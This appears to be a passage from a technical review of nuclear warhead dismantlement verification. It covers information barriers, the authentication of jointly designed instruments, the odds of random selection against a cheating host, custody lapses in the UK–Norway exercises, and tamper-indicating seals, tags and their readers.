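American laboratories had worked on the same problem for longer. Some of their instruments test attributes, as the AVNG and the UK–Norway barrier do. Others compare an item with a *template*, a stored measurement of a reference item that both sides accept as genuine. Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, note that template instruments can use simpler detectors and finish in minutes instead of hours. But the parties have to store the template, which is secret, and they need a genuine weapon to make it from. Inspectors might pick one at random from a missile or other delivery system.

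Brookhaven National Laboratory began work on CIVET (Controlled Intrusiveness Verification Technology) in the late 1980s. NNSA describes it as a template system that compared gamma-ray intensities from several objects to determine which were identical, but Kütt and Glaser classify it as an attribute system. The same hardware could in principle have done either job. The design called for encrypting the template with two keys, one held by each side, so that neither could read or change it alone. The software check during operation also required both keys. This amounts to joint custody of the data, even when the storage medium is in one side's building. The inspector still has to check the hardware, because the keys do not guarantee that the processor using them is sound.

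Sandia relied more on the enclosure. Seager (2007), in *Trusted Radiation Attribute Demonstration System (TRADS) and Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS)*, says the laboratory developed TRADS in fiscal year 1999 to authenticate weapons and components under START III, a treaty the United States and Russia planned but never concluded. TRADS measures attributes, while TRIS compares templates. In TRIS, one computer, the "red side", handles everything secret, and a second, the "black side", passes only harmless messages to the display.

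Sandia developed the first TRIS between 1999 and 2001. Weber, Strother and colleagues explain in *Next Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System (NG-TRIS)* that its analyser, which sorts the detector's pulses by energy, was outside the protected enclosure. Someone could therefore have altered the data before they reached the trusted computers. One programmable chip also held data that the software checks did not cover. Later versions moved the analyser inside. *Third Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System (3G-TRIS)* describes a further version with the same two sides, modern computers and rearranged enclosures. Each update gives both parties a new design to examine.

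The American and British teams tried TRIS and TRADS on a detailed warhead mock-up and found that TRADS's estimate of the minimum mass depended crucially on assumptions about the object. In one campaign, no single technique confirmed all the declared attributes. An instrument's assumptions can be wrong even when its enclosure shows that nobody has altered it.

Specialists at VNIITF, a Russian nuclear weapons institute in Snezhinsk, evaluated Sandia's trusted processor and then began to develop their own. Kryukov, Talantov and colleagues (2007), in *Trusted Processor*, attribute its strict design limits to the sensitivity of the measurements. A Sandia engineer co-wrote the paper, so the project was hardly a rejection of the American work. Still, it pointed towards a separate processor for each country, and each would then have to authenticate the other's device.

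The United States and Britain began designing equipment together in 2013 as a result of their 2011 exercise. Their Portal Monitor for Arms Control is meant to detect small quantities of fissile material as they pass through a doorway. The partners planned to try the first version in a nuclear weapons facility and use it to rehearse certification and authentication at every stage from development to deployment. A monitor that only raises an alarm is a good place to start because it collects less information that must be kept secret than an instrument that measures a warhead. More capable monitors could distinguish treaty items from other radioactive sources, but *Advanced Portal Monitoring for Arms Control Treaty Verification* cautions that they would need information barriers and protection against tampering.

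### A processor from the 1970s

Kütt and Glaser concluded in 2019 that thirty years of research had produced no information barrier that satisfied both host and inspector, and they blamed a lack of trust in the electronics. Their remedy was a processor too old and too simple to hide much. The MOS 6502, which ran many early home computers, has 4,237 transistors, while current processors have billions. Its makers in the 1970s could hardly have planted a fault to defeat an instrument that nobody had yet thought of. Enthusiasts have since photographed the chip and reconstructed its complete circuit. Kütt and Glaser compare the hardware of several information barriers:

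| Device | Main processor | Clock speed | Operating software |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIVET | Intel 186 | 6–25 MHz | Custom |
| American system shown in August 2000 | Intel 386SX and 486DX | 25 and 66 MHz | ROM-DOS, Windows |
| Second-generation TRIS | AMD 586 | 133 MHz | ROM-DOS |
| UK–Norway barrier | ATmega2560 | 16 MHz | Custom |
| Kütt and Glaser's first prototype (2015) | Xilinx Zynq-7010 | 866 MHz | Linux |
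| Kütt and Glaser's second prototype (2019) | MOS 6502 | 1 MHz | Apple IIe's built-in software |

The second prototype is an Apple IIe computer with two added circuit cards, one to power a sodium-iodide detector and one to convert its pulses into numbers. The program takes up about 4,000 bytes. It records 262,144 gamma rays, which would take two to three minutes at the rate expected in an inspection. It then sorts them into twelve broad energy bins and compares the number in each bin, *M*, with the number in the template, *T*:

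χ² = Σ (*M* − *T*)² ÷ *T*, summed over the twelve bins

If the template has 10,000 gamma rays in a bin, chance alone will usually move a new measurement by about 100, which adds 1 to the total. A difference of 300 adds 9. The item passes if the total stays below a threshold the parties negotiate.

In the test, the genuine item was a cobalt-60 source, and the fake was the same source with a little caesium-137 added. Kütt and Glaser measured each 150 times and found the two sets of scores clearly distinct, with a provisional threshold of 100. This is encouraging, but 150 measurements without an error are compatible with a true error rate of about 2 per cent. The template was also the average of 150 measurements, which would take at least five hours at the expected rate. A template from a single short measurement would be less precise.

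The processor's age is reassuring only if the processor really is old. Manufacturers still make the 6502, and enthusiasts have reproduced it on modern programmable chips, so a host could put a modern imitation in an old casing. Kütt and Glaser suggest comparing the chip with the known circuit by X-ray microscopy, or finding a way to confirm its age. The two added cards are new, so the inspector would have to check them in the ordinary way.

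*Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) describes a circuit that uses separate analogue components throughout, from data collection to analysis. The method sends neutrons through an object and measures which energies are absorbed, since these differ between isotopes. Earlier versions recorded a full spectrum, whereas the new circuit counts only the neutrons in selected energy windows. It is still a proof of concept. An inspector could trace such a circuit without reading any code, although a host left alone with it could still replace a component.

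### Matching the unit to the drawings

The British and Norwegian designers thought that a jointly designed instrument still needed to be kept under custody. In 2015 they described authenticating equipment and then keeping it under a chain of custody as elaborate and time-consuming. They called their barrier a research tool and expected it to be challenging to use in real inspections.

In *Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification Systems*, Brotz describes how parties can maintain trust from the first agreement to the working device. They begin with a complete list of requirements, so any function not on the list is forbidden. At each stage, they compare the new product with the last one they trusted. For a circuit board, they check the circuit diagram against the requirements, the list of connections against the diagram, the layout against the list, and the finished board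 against the layout.

Some of these comparisons are exact, so the program in the device fails if it differs from the approved copy by a single bit. In a *functional comparison*, the two products have different forms, such as source code and the compiled program, and someone has to show that the new one does the same job and nothing more. This leaves room for doubt, and Brotz notes that many of the tools needed do not yet exist, though machine-checked proofs could help with software. Brotz would judge each tool by how often it accepts a faithful product and how often it catches an altered one. To test a tool, one organisation could make the alterations and another could look for them without knowing where they were.

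Joint design makes the functional comparisons easier because the two sides can do them during the work, before the parts are enclosed. It does not protect the finished instrument afterwards. Brotz treats equipment as supplied by whichever party last had sole control of it, even if that party bought it from a shop. By this rule, once each laboratory had sole control of its prototype, AWE's was British equipment and the other was Norwegian, although both came from the same design.

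Hosts had such control under New START. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) reports that inspectors who brought their own equipment had to send it 30 days before an inspection. The host had eight hours to examine the equipment and could partly dismantle it with the inspector present. Between uses, the equipment stayed in a building the host controlled. The inspectors themselves mainly checked whether the detectors responded to a calibration source. That may have been enough for simple neutron counters, which were mostly used to confirm that an object was *not* nuclear, but it would be a weak check on an instrument that identifies warheads.

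Vavrek and colleagues demonstrated how a host could cheat by altering a software library that the measuring program used, while leaving the program itself unchanged. During the known hours of an inspection, the altered code counted a random 10 per cent of the gamma rays twice. A host could then remove a tenth of the fissile material from a weapon and still obtain roughly the expected count. Comparing the measuring program with its approved copy would not reveal the change.

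They also tested a countermeasure. Before handing over the device, the inspector runs it through a secret random sequence of settings, such as detector voltage, gain and measuring time, and records the results. When the device comes back, the inspector repeats the sequence and looks for differences too large to be chance. With a caesium-137 source and a sodium-iodide detector, this revealed both kinds of tampering the researchers tried. The method tests hardware and software together, but the device must certainly be sound when the inspector records the first results. Malicious code could also delete itself after the warhead measurement, so Vavrek and colleagues suggest running the second test before that measurement if the treaty allows it. For the UK–Norway barrier's data-processing module, the second test could only be run then, because the inspector would not get the module back.

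Vavrek and colleagues assume that a host with a state's resources can defeat most seals, locks and passwords undetected. If they are right, inspectors also need to compare the hardware with the drawings, sometimes including the inside of the chips. A thorough comparison may destroy the unit, which is another reason to build duplicates.

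## Random selection and the custody of spare units

Inspectors can dismantle randomly selected copies of an instrument to get evidence about the copy that will measure the warhead. The host presents several identical units before anyone knows which ones the inspectors will dismantle, so any unit it has altered may be one they open. This works only if nobody changes or replaces a unit after the selection.

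### The selection and the custody around it

In 2010 MacArthur, Hauck and colleagues, in *Random Selection as a Confidence-Building Tool*, described the selection itself. The 2012 paper by MacArthur and colleagues added the steps before and after it. Together they give this sequence:

1. The two sides design the unit together.
2. The host certifies several identical copies.
3. The inspectors pick one copy at random for use and one or more others to take home.
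4. The remaining copies go into storage under joint seal, as spares.
5. The inspectors dismantle their copies in their own laboratory and compare them with the agreed design.
6. The two sides test the copy for use together at the host's site, then measure the warhead with it.

The custody duties differ from copy to copy:

| Copies | Who guards them | From | Until |
|---|---|---|---|
| For use | Host | Certification | Inspection |
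| For use | Inspector | Selection | Inspection |
| For dismantling | Inspector | Selection | Arrival at the inspector's laboratory |
| Spares | Both, under joint seal | Selection | A replacement is needed |

Both sides have to guard the copy that will be used from selection until inspection, so joint custody matters most in that period. The inspectors also have to guard the copies they take home, because a host could replace an altered copy with a sound one before the inspectors leave the country.

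Random selection moves the checking to another place and time, as MacArthur and colleagues explained in 2010. A visiting inspector may get a few hours with an instrument while the host's staff watch, whereas a laboratory at home can spend months reconstructing the hardware and software completely. But the inspectors then have to keep track of more than one unit, which is hard when the instrument is large and stands in a host building far from the border.

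They therefore recommended building instruments from modules. Their example was a neutron counter made of six slabs, with one germanium detector underneath. Inspectors could take home a slab or two, but a room-sized system like the AVNG would be hard to ship. Modules are also cheaper to duplicate, though very small ones are easy to lose track of. They thought size now mattered more than complexity, since a laboratory could examine even a complicated module if it was small enough to carry. That argument holds only if the laboratory would find any change, and complexity makes changes easier to miss.

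### Seals in a plastic bag

The UK-Norway Initiative's *Further Research into Managed Access of Inspectors During Warhead Dismantlement Verification* describes a December 2010 exercise in which Britain and Norway tried random selection, using seals. British staff played the host, "Torland", and set up a low-security building on an AWE site to resemble a high-security one. Norwegian experts played the inspectors from "Luvania". The planners told the host team to put security first, act as if it had little experience of inspections, and offer help only when asked. The teams negotiated on the first day, visited the building on the second and reviewed the exercise on the third.

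The inspectors wanted to try different seals on a weapon container. Torland, the host, insisted that its own staff supply and operate all the equipment, so that the inspectors could not take measurements secretly. The inspectors replied that both sides had to be able to trust the equipment. As a compromise, the teams agreed that the inspectors could take away a random sample of the host's seals for testing and check the other seals once the host had fitted them.

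On the second day, Torland laid out seals of a type both sides had agreed on. None of them had yet entered the high-security area. The inspectors picked two sets at random. They took the first set off the site and destroyed it in their analysis. The second set went into a clear plastic bag, which the host's staff carried and the inspectors were supposed to keep in view at all times. In the storage building, the host's staff fixed these seals to the container and took reference photographs. One inspector then approached the container and checked the seals by hand.

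The bag was a very simple form of joint custody, in which one side held the seals while the other watched. It failed because both sides lost sight of the seals at times between selecting them and fitting them to the container. The paper does not say where, but it could have happened at many points on the route. The inspectors passed through identity checks and searches, and changed into protective clothing at a barrier inside the building. Only four of them could enter at a time, for at most 75 minutes. They had thought that the time limit applied only to the room with the container, but Torland applied it to the whole building, so changing clothes used up much of their time. Torland had assigned extra escorts, but they still found the sealing hard to manage.

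Each gap gave the host a chance to substitute another seal. The host had reason to worry too, because when its staff could not see the bag, they could not be sure that no inspector had touched the seals.

The teams also did not settle arrangements for the seal reader, which records a seal's identifying features and later checks them. On the first day they agreed that they needed to discuss the reader and how to handle its data, but they ran out of time and left both for a future monitoring plan. This matters because a host could alter the reader to show every seal as intact, however carefully the inspectors had selected the seals. The host also controlled the inspectors' notes. Its staff issued the notepads, kept them when the inspectors left, and handed over photocopies of the pages that security had cleared.

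The UK-Norway Initiative's conference slides, *The United Kingdom* (May 2012), conclude that random selection "went some way to compensate for" the host's supply of equipment. They call the management of equipment and data unsatisfactory. The fuller paper describes fitting and checking the seals as "awkward" because nobody had designed the equipment or the escorting for this task. The inspectors completed their visit but had little confidence in its results.

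The random selection worked, probably because it took place before the seals entered the secure area. Custody was harder because it had to continue through searches, doors and a change of clothes. In December 2011 the partners discussed their work with delegates from twelve states without nuclear weapons, and the UK-Norway Initiative's *Report on the UKNI Non Nuclear Weapon States Workshop* records wide agreement that systems both sides could trust still needed major technical development. The partners also planned to develop procedures for "trusted deployment" of their information barrier.

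### The odds for a cheating host

The exercise paper does not give the number of seals in each set, so nobody can calculate how likely the sample was to expose cheating. In the general case, suppose the host presents *N* units and has altered *k* of them. The inspectors pick one for use and dismantle *n* others. The host succeeds if the unit in use is altered and none of the dismantled units is.

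The chance that the unit in use is altered is *k*/*N*. If it is, *N* − 1 units remain, of which *N* − *k* are sound, and the inspectors must happen to take all *n* of theirs from the sound ones. Writing C(*a*, *b*) for the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*:

chance of success = (*k*/*N*) × C(*N* − *k*, *n*) ÷ C(*N* − 1, *n*)

With ten units, four dismantled and two altered, this is 2/10 × 70/126, or 11.1 per cent. The table gives the other possible outcomes as well, assuming that the laboratory always recognises an altered unit:

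| Units altered (of ten) | Host succeeds | Inspectors find an altered unit | Altered units are all among the spares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 40.0% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 11.1% | 66.7% | 22.2% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 83.3% | 8.3% |
| 4 | 4.8% | 92.9% | 2.4% |

Altering a second unit improves the host's chance by about one percentage point but raises the risk of discovery from 40 to 67 per cent. A host that fears discovery would therefore alter at most one unit.

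If the host alters just one unit in a batch of *N*, its chance of success is 1/*N*. Dismantling more units makes discovery more likely, but only a larger batch reduces that chance. If the host alters several units, dismantling more does reduce its chance, so the inspectors need both a large batch and a large sample. With twenty units, the host's best chance is 9.4 per cent if the inspectors dismantle four and 5.3 per cent if they dismantle nine.

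In a very large batch, what matters is the share of units the host alters, *f*. Its chance of success is then approximately:

*f* × (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If the host alters a larger share *f* of the units, the unit in use is more likely to be altered, but the inspectors are also more likely to dismantle an altered one. The chance that the unit in use is altered and none of the *n* dismantled units are is *f*(1 − *f*)ⁿ. Setting the derivative to zero gives 1 − *f* = *nf*, so the best share for the host is *f* = 1/(*n* + 1). If the inspectors dismantle four units, the host does best to alter one in five, which gives it an 8.2 per cent chance. If they dismantle nineteen, it does best to alter one in twenty, and its chance falls to 1.9 per cent.

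Repeated inspections make tampering more likely to be discovered if each one uses a new batch. A host that alters one unit in ten in every batch has a 60 per cent chance of avoiding discovery in a single inspection, but less than an 8 per cent chance over five.

### Four assumptions behind the figures

The calculation assumes that the selection is random. If the inspectors usually take the units nearest to them, the host can put the altered ones at the back. The inspectors could instead number the units and throw dice in front of both teams once the batch is on the table.

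A second assumption is that nobody swaps a unit afterwards. A host that expects a few unobserved minutes with the chosen unit does not need to alter anything in the batch. It can present ten sound units, let the inspectors dismantle four, and then replace the one chosen for use. If it has a 20 per cent chance of making the swap unseen, its chance of success is also 20 per cent, almost double the best figure in the table, and the laboratory will find nothing wrong. In the 2010 exercise, custody lapsed during a single day's visit. Under those conditions, a lapse in custody would probably matter much more than sample size.

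The figures also assume that the agreed design is sound. If it contains a flaw that the host knows about and the inspector does not, every copy has the same flaw and still matches the drawings. This can happen even with a careful joint design, as the faults in the UK–Norway algorithm showed.

Finally, the table assumes that dismantling an altered unit always reveals the change. In practice a laboratory may miss one, as Brotz's doubts about functional comparisons and the altered library that Vavrek and colleagues tested both suggest. Suppose the laboratory has a chance *d* of finding the change in each altered unit, independently of the others. The host can then afford to alter more units. For ten units with four dismantled, its best options are:

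| Chance of finding the change in an altered unit | Best number to alter | Host's chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 | 11.1% |
| 80% | 2 | 12.9% |
| 50% | 4 | 18.1% |
| 25% | 8 | 33.3% |
| 0% | 10 | 100% |

In a very large batch, the host's best chance is the earlier figure divided by *d*, as long as *d* is at least 1/(*n* + 1), so halving the laboratory's success rate doubles that chance.

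Even this may be too favourable to the inspectors, because a laboratory that misses a change in one copy will probably miss the same change in the next. In the extreme case, the laboratory's methods have a 50 per cent chance of revealing the change in every copy and otherwise reveal it in none. The host's best strategy is then to alter all ten units, which succeeds half the time. Dismantling more copies in the same way would not help. The inspectors would do better to examine each copy differently, for instance by cutting open the chips in one and reading out all the memory in another.

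A laboratory can also raise a false alarm. If it wrongly reports a change in 2 per cent of sound units and dismantles four from an honest host, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 8 per cent. The host cannot easily defend itself against the accusation, because the inspectors did the work alone in another country.

A similar problem caused friction in the US–UK exercise of 2010–2011. According to a review by Hauck and Russell of Los Alamos, quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*, the inspectors did not expect to have to justify accepting or rejecting equipment. The host expected an equal part in authentication, partly because a badly handled check could make an honest state appear to have broken the treaty. The inspectors found the host's requests controlling, and their refusals made the host doubt their sincerity. Keeping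 an untouched copy from the same batch under joint seal could reduce such disputes by letting the two sides look for the reported change together.

### When the inspector supplies the units

If the inspector builds the units, the host has to worry that one of them contains a hidden transmitter or memory chip. The host cannot let the inspector also choose freely from the batch, because the inspector could choose the unit with the hidden part. The host therefore needs to make its own random selection or examine every unit.

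Random selection alone is unlikely to satisfy the host. If one unit in ten has a hidden chip, there is still a 10 per cent chance that it will be the one used on the warhead, however many of the others the host dismantles. An inspector might accept those odds, since a host that keeps cheating will probably be discovered eventually, but the host cannot undo even a single leak.

Under New START's *Annex on Inspection Activities*, an inspecting state that wanted to use its own neutron detectors first sent the host one item of each model to buy or examine. The host had 30 days to approve or refuse the equipment. Vavrek and colleagues describe the 30 days as a deadline for sending equipment before an inspection, but in the treaty text this is the time the host has to answer.

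The inspecting state had chosen the first item, so the host could learn little from it about later ones. The host could therefore examine every later set. The inspecting state brought one to three sets to each point of entry, where inspectors arrive in the country. After the host's eight-hour examination, the sets were stored in a secure room, in tamper-proof containers supplied by the inspecting state. Arriving inspectors checked the containers, chose one set, and had up to four hours to confirm that it worked. If all the containers had been tampered with, the inspectors could use another set they had brought with them.

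The Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission's *Procedures for the Use of Radiation Detection Equipment*, an earlier agreement under the 1991 START treaty, contains nearly the same rules but gives the host five days for its examination.

The inspectors' choice among stored sets gave little protection against a host that could open the containers unnoticed. If the inspectors dismantle nothing, the formula reduces to *k*/*N*, so a host that alters every set always succeeds. The system depended mainly on the containers and on the inspecting state's presence during the examination.

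For jointly built units, each side could take copies from the same batch to dismantle. Selecting them by dice would again be better than free choice, because either side might have altered a unit during production. The inspectors should pick first, because if the host could first remove two sound copies from a batch of ten, a single altered unit among the remaining eight would have a 12.5 per cent chance of being selected for use, up from 10 per cent.

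### Why an exposed unit cannot go back

An inspector may not take home a unit that has held secret information. According to the 2012 paper by MacArthur and colleagues, no component should retain secret information when the power is off. But the host cannot be sure that a foreign laboratory would recover nothing from the unit, as with the UK–Norway barrier's data-processing module. Torland applied a similar rule even to seals, which measure nothing, and kept those fitted to the container in the building.

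Whether the rule is necessary depends on what a unit records. Under New START, inspectors took their own broken neutron detectors out of the host country. Those detectors produced only simple counts, which both sides saw and wrote into the inspection report.

Once a unit has measured a warhead, the inspectors can examine only spares that have never been near one. If they later doubt a result, they can dismantle another spare. They would learn more about the batch, but not whether someone had changed the unit that produced the result.

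The rule also complicates repairs. If the unit in use fails, the inspectors cannot take it home to find out why, and the two sides have to replace it with a spare. A host can cause such a failure on purpose. In the example with ten units, four dismantled and one altered, the host's chance of getting the altered unit into use rises from 10 to 20 per cent after one replacement. If it can force the use of all five spares, the chance reaches 60 per cent. The inspectors could require a new batch after each failure, or dismantle some of the remaining spares before accepting a replacement, but either would cost more.

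Used units are also a risk if the host alone keeps them, because it could practise alterations on their genuine casings and circuit boards or use these parts to build a convincing substitute. To prevent this, the two sides could keep each unit under joint seal until it is no longer needed, then destroy it together.

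## How seals and tags are applied and checked by two parties

Spare instruments, used instruments and warhead containers may spend months under seal in the host's building. The inspector needs to know that nobody has opened the closure or replaced the seal. The host needs to know that the seal hides no sensor, is safe near explosives and will not cause a false accusation. In the 2009 exercise, Norway and the United Kingdom used tags and seals to identify each container holding the imaginary warhead or its parts, and to show that nobody had opened the container and that no material had left the rooms during dismantlement.

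### One sealing operation

An adhesive seal holds only as well as the surface beneath it, so surface preparation comes first. Merkle, Horak and colleagues (2010), in *Automated Reflective Particle Tag System for Physical Authentication*, describe how Sandia engineers rubbed surfaces lightly with an abrasive and wiped them with alcohol before applying a tag. When they pulled samples apart, most broke inside the tag material, but on painted steel at −50 °C the paint came away. In the 2009 exercise, some seals also peeled off painted walls. The host has to agree to the choice of surface, which was one of the points the two teams negotiated in that exercise. The inspectors also need to understand what they are sealing. In the 2010 exercise, according to the UK-Norway Initiative, they knew too little about the container's design to judge which seals would work on it.

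Each side must be able to recognise the seal. A serial number may be enough for a host that supplies its own seals. In 2009 the inspectors added their own mark, glitter in adhesive, shortly before use. They did this in their station, a room where they could work with few restrictions, outside the high-security area.

The host's staff applied the seals while the inspectors supervised, so the inspectors did not touch a weapon container. However, the inspectors have to see the whole closure during the work, including the parts that the worker's hands cover. Someone then takes a reference photograph. In the 2011 US–UK exercise, a British host took it while an American inspector watched.

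The photograph is useful only if someone can repeat it from nearly the same position. Tolk's *Reflective Particle Technology for Identification of Critical Components*, which covers Sandia's work up to 1992, gives a tolerance of about one millimetre for Sandia's particle tags. Beyond that, the pattern of reflections changes significantly. NNSA reports that the 2008 US–UK exercise showed the benefit of image-alignment tools, which help the photographer return to the original position. In 2009 the inspectors could place seals almost anywhere but had trouble photographing those in awkward spots.

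From then on, the stored image matters as much as the seal, because a host that could replace both would produce a perfect match. In 2009 the two sides held measurement data jointly until the host released them to the inspectors' station. Norway and the United Kingdom thought a host would probably let photographs of seals leave the secure area, but not computers or complicated data files. Each side would be safest taking a copy of the image on the day of sealing. This would protect the inspector if the host changed the stored image, and the host if the inspector later produced a different one.

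At the next visit, the inspectors examine the seal, the closure and the surface around it, and someone takes a second photograph under the same conditions as the first. In 2009 the inspectors took the images back to their station and used their own software to compare them.

The images may differ for innocent reasons, such as a camera that was slightly out of place or out of focus, or a trolley that scraped the seal. Merkle and colleagues were developing software to distinguish a scratched but intact tag from one with a cut or missing piece. It makes sense to take another photograph first and then use a magnifier. Tolk recommends using a small hand-held microscope to check that the particles have the right size and shape and to look for signs that someone has moved the tag from another object.

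If the difference remains, the inspectors can no longer rely on the seal for the period since the last good check. They are not allowed to open the container, so they have to look for other evidence, such as camera recordings or a new measurement through an information barrier. They may also want the seal for laboratory analysis. An agreement should state in advance who removes a suspect seal, who watches and who keeps it, because each side could otherwise accuse the other of causing the damage.

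### Why the inspector adds glitter

If the host supplies the seals and keeps identical spares, it could cut a seal, open the container and fit a spare, and the inspectors would later find an intact seal of the right type. A serial number would not help much, since the supplier can probably print the same number twice. For this reason Anderson, Beach and colleagues (2012), in *Verification of Nuclear Weapon Dismantlement*, a British Pugwash review of the UK programme, say that seals generally need tags.

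Glitter works as a tag because its flakes settle in a random pattern that neither the host nor the inspectors can reproduce. The host has other seals, but none with that pattern. Examining the tag closely does not help the host copy it, so the inspectors' protection does not depend on a hidden function. This avoids much of the usual conflict between certification and authentication.

The glitter protects the seal only after the inspectors first photograph it. If they photograph the seal in their station and again after the host's staff have attached it, they can detect a swap between the two photographs. That would have made the lapses with the plastic bag in 2010 less serious. But glitter cannot show whether someone has opened the genuine seal and closed it again, so the seal itself must be built to reveal that.

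Sandia's Reflective Particle Tag is a more demanding version of the same idea. Tolk attributes its reasoning to a colleague, Don Bauder, who held that a determined opponent can duplicate any designed pattern, any surface feature and any two-dimensional pattern. A random three-dimensional pattern is the hardest to copy. The tag therefore holds thousands of irregular flakes of hematite, a shiny iron ore, at different depths and angles in a clear adhesive. In the batch that Merkle and colleagues tested, the flakes averaged about 0.18 millimetres across. Different flakes shine depending on the direction of the light, so a counterfeiter would have to reproduce the position and tilt of each one. The adhesive has to grip the surface strongly enough to break into small pieces if anyone tries to peel the tag off.

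### Comparing two images

In *blink comparison*, a screen switches rapidly between two aligned images. Unchanged flakes appear still, while a missing or displaced flake flickers or jumps. Norway and the United Kingdom found the method very effective in 2009. Participants disagreed about whether to rely on human judgement, and they thought automation was worth considering.

Tolk found that experienced operators could match printed photographs very reliably, much as people recognise constellations, but could not detect the small variations in a careful counterfeit. Blinking, which alternates two images in the same position, should help because a slight shift is easier to notice as movement than in two pictures side by side.

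Computers have matched images of tags well when the lighting was controlled. *Reflective Particle Tag for Arms Control and Safeguards Authentication* (Gonzales, Wang and colleagues, 2009) compared one image of each of 244 tags with a library of 4,932 images, making about 1.2 million comparisons. The program looks for small features that appear in both images, then checks whether a single shift, rotation and change of scale can account for their positions. Two images of the same tag under the same lighting shared 45 per cent of their features on average, against 0.02 per cent for other pairs. Poor focus lowered the score of some genuine pairs to as little as 3.3 per cent, but no false pair scored above 0.5 per cent. After a further check on the size of the shift, the program accepted all 1,005 genuine pairs and no others.

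Anderson and colleagues report that specialists at AWE, by contrast, found comparison by eye worked better than comparison by computer, partly because changing light levels interfered with the software. The two results are compatible because Sandia's tag readers provide their own lighting. They suggest that a plant with variable lighting needs either a shielded reader or a person at the screen to make the comparison.

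The Sandia test provides little evidence about deliberate copies, because the library contained only ordinary tags. Their random patterns are easy to tell apart, but a cheating host would try to make one pattern resemble another. Gonzales and colleagues also acknowledged that their program could not yet detect a change to a small area of a genuine tag. They planned to subtract one aligned image from the other and look for differences too large to be chance.

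Merkle and colleagues tested a later prototype 1,543 times on three tags. The software failed to complete the task in 14 per cent of the trials, usually because it misread the tag's label, but it verified the tag correctly in all the others. At that rate, an inspector would need a second attempt on about one seal in seven, a noticeable delay for someone in protective clothing with 75 minutes in the building.

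### What each type can show

The main types differ in what they reveal and in what the parties need to check them:

| Type | What it can show | Power while in place | How the parties check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adhesive seal | Peeling or cutting of a film across a joint | None | By eye, or with a camera if it has a random mark |
| Metal loop seal | Opening of the seal or cutting of its wire | None | By eye, then in a laboratory |
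| Passive fibre-optic seal | Cutting of the loop, replacement of the seal | None | Light source and camera |
| Active fibre-optic seal | Interruption of the light, and when it happened | Battery or mains | Electronic reader |
| Reflective particle tag | Replacement or removal of the tag; opening, if it lies across a seam | None | Camera with lights at several angles |
| Ultrasonic tag | Replacement of the marked object | None | Ultrasonic probe and computer |
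| Active electronic seal | A break or change in a monitored circuit, often with the time | Usually a battery | Electronic reader |
| Tamper-indicating enclosure | Entry through any part of the surface | Only if it monitors itself continuously | By eye, with special lighting or with a fibre-optic reader |

A loop seal holds the two ends of a wire that runs through a latch. The IAEA has used a copper-and-brass one since the 1960s. Its cap snaps onto its base, and both have unique markings on the inside. The IAEA's *New Seals to Verify the Use of Nuclear Material and Technology* explains that the inspector examines the wire and the sealed enclosure, then cuts the wire and takes the seal to headquarters in Vienna for a further check. The IAEA can then examine it with its own laboratory and instruments, but the result comes late and the container needs a new seal at once.

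Its replacement, which the IAEA demonstrated in 2022, is a coin-sized seal of aluminium and polycarbonate that needs no battery. An inspector can check it on the spot with a hand-held device. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the device has a special lens and light, takes three reference photographs when the inspector attaches the seal, and takes more at each later check for comparison. The IAEA verified 27,900 seals in 2021, so not having to send each one to Vienna saves considerable work. The seal's components have unique patterns etched into their surfaces. Under Bauder's rules, an opponent could in principle copy a surface pattern, so the seal's other tamper-indicating features matter too.

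A fibre-optic seal uses a loop of light-carrying fibre instead of wire. One passive type contains a bundle of strands, some of which the inspector cuts at random when closing the seal. The resulting pattern of light and dark strand ends is the seal's fingerprint. An active type sends light round the loop continuously and records the time if the light stops. The two sides can compare that time with building records, which can make it valuable evidence, but the seal needs a clock, a memory and a power source that the host must certify and the inspector must authenticate.

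An ultrasonic tag is read with a probe that sends high-frequency sound into a solid, where irregularities beneath the surface return a distinctive pattern of echoes. American and British specialists examined one version, the Ultrasonic Intrinsic Tag, at a workshop in 2006. It uses irregularities in the object's own material, so there is no label to remove. Tolk considers features that are part of the object the most secure kind of identification. However, the probe may have to touch the container, which some hosts would refuse to allow.

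Active electronic seals can use random variation too. Nextgov's *Physical security tech goes nuclear* (2015) describes a Sandia seal whose fingerprint comes from tiny manufacturing differences in its circuits. Lifting or sliding the film that holds the seal to the surface changes the electrical resistance, which changes the fingerprint. The seal then cannot give the correct response to a digital reader, because that response depends on a secret key linked to the fingerprint. The reader can check the seal from a distance, which would save time in a large store. However, this requires the seal to communicate with another device, and a host will want to examine that communication closely in a building full of warheads.

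### Enclosures

Tamper-indicating enclosures protect the walls of a container as well as its opening. After their 2008 exercise, the American and British teams worked on enclosures for monitoring equipment. The British concentrated on a housing for a surveillance camera, while the Americans adapted a fibre-optic container developed at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. The teams used versions of both in 2011 and afterwards listed enclosures for further development.

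Anderson and colleagues describe AWE's fibre-optic enclosure. Designers embed a network of optical fibres in a plastic or fabric shell and run them to a single point, where an instrument measures the light coming through. A hole would cut or bend some fibres and probably change the signal, even if the intruder repaired the shell. In 2012 AWE thought the method was promising but was not yet sure it was the best use of optical fibres or the best kind of enclosure.

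The enclosure's material determines how inspectors check for entry. In the 2011 exercise, an American inspector used optical polarimetry, which measures how a material changes the polarisation of light. In clear plastic, this can reveal stress left by cutting or heating. The method needs no electronics inside the enclosure, but the inspector has to reach every side of it. A network of embedded fibres could also cover hidden sides, if both parties trust the instrument connected to it.

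AWE considered most recent IAEA work on seals and tags too complex for a dismantlement plant. A civil nuclear store may accept a battery-powered seal that reports its own status, but a building that contains high explosive has stricter rules about electrical equipment. These rules favour passive seals and enclosures, whose checks depend more on a separate reader.

### Who can trust the reader?

The teams in 2010 postponed the question of the seal reader, which can be complicated. Sandia National Laboratories' patent *Non-contact rapid reader system for reflective particle tags* describes a camera surrounded by lights, and a computer that checks the alignment, records a burst of images and compares two sets of images. The host would have to certify every part of this device, and the inspector would have to authenticate it.

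In 2009, the parties used the host's equipment to take the photographs and the inspectors' own software to compare them elsewhere. This protected the inspectors from a rigged comparison program, but a rigged camera could still supply an old image instead of a new one.

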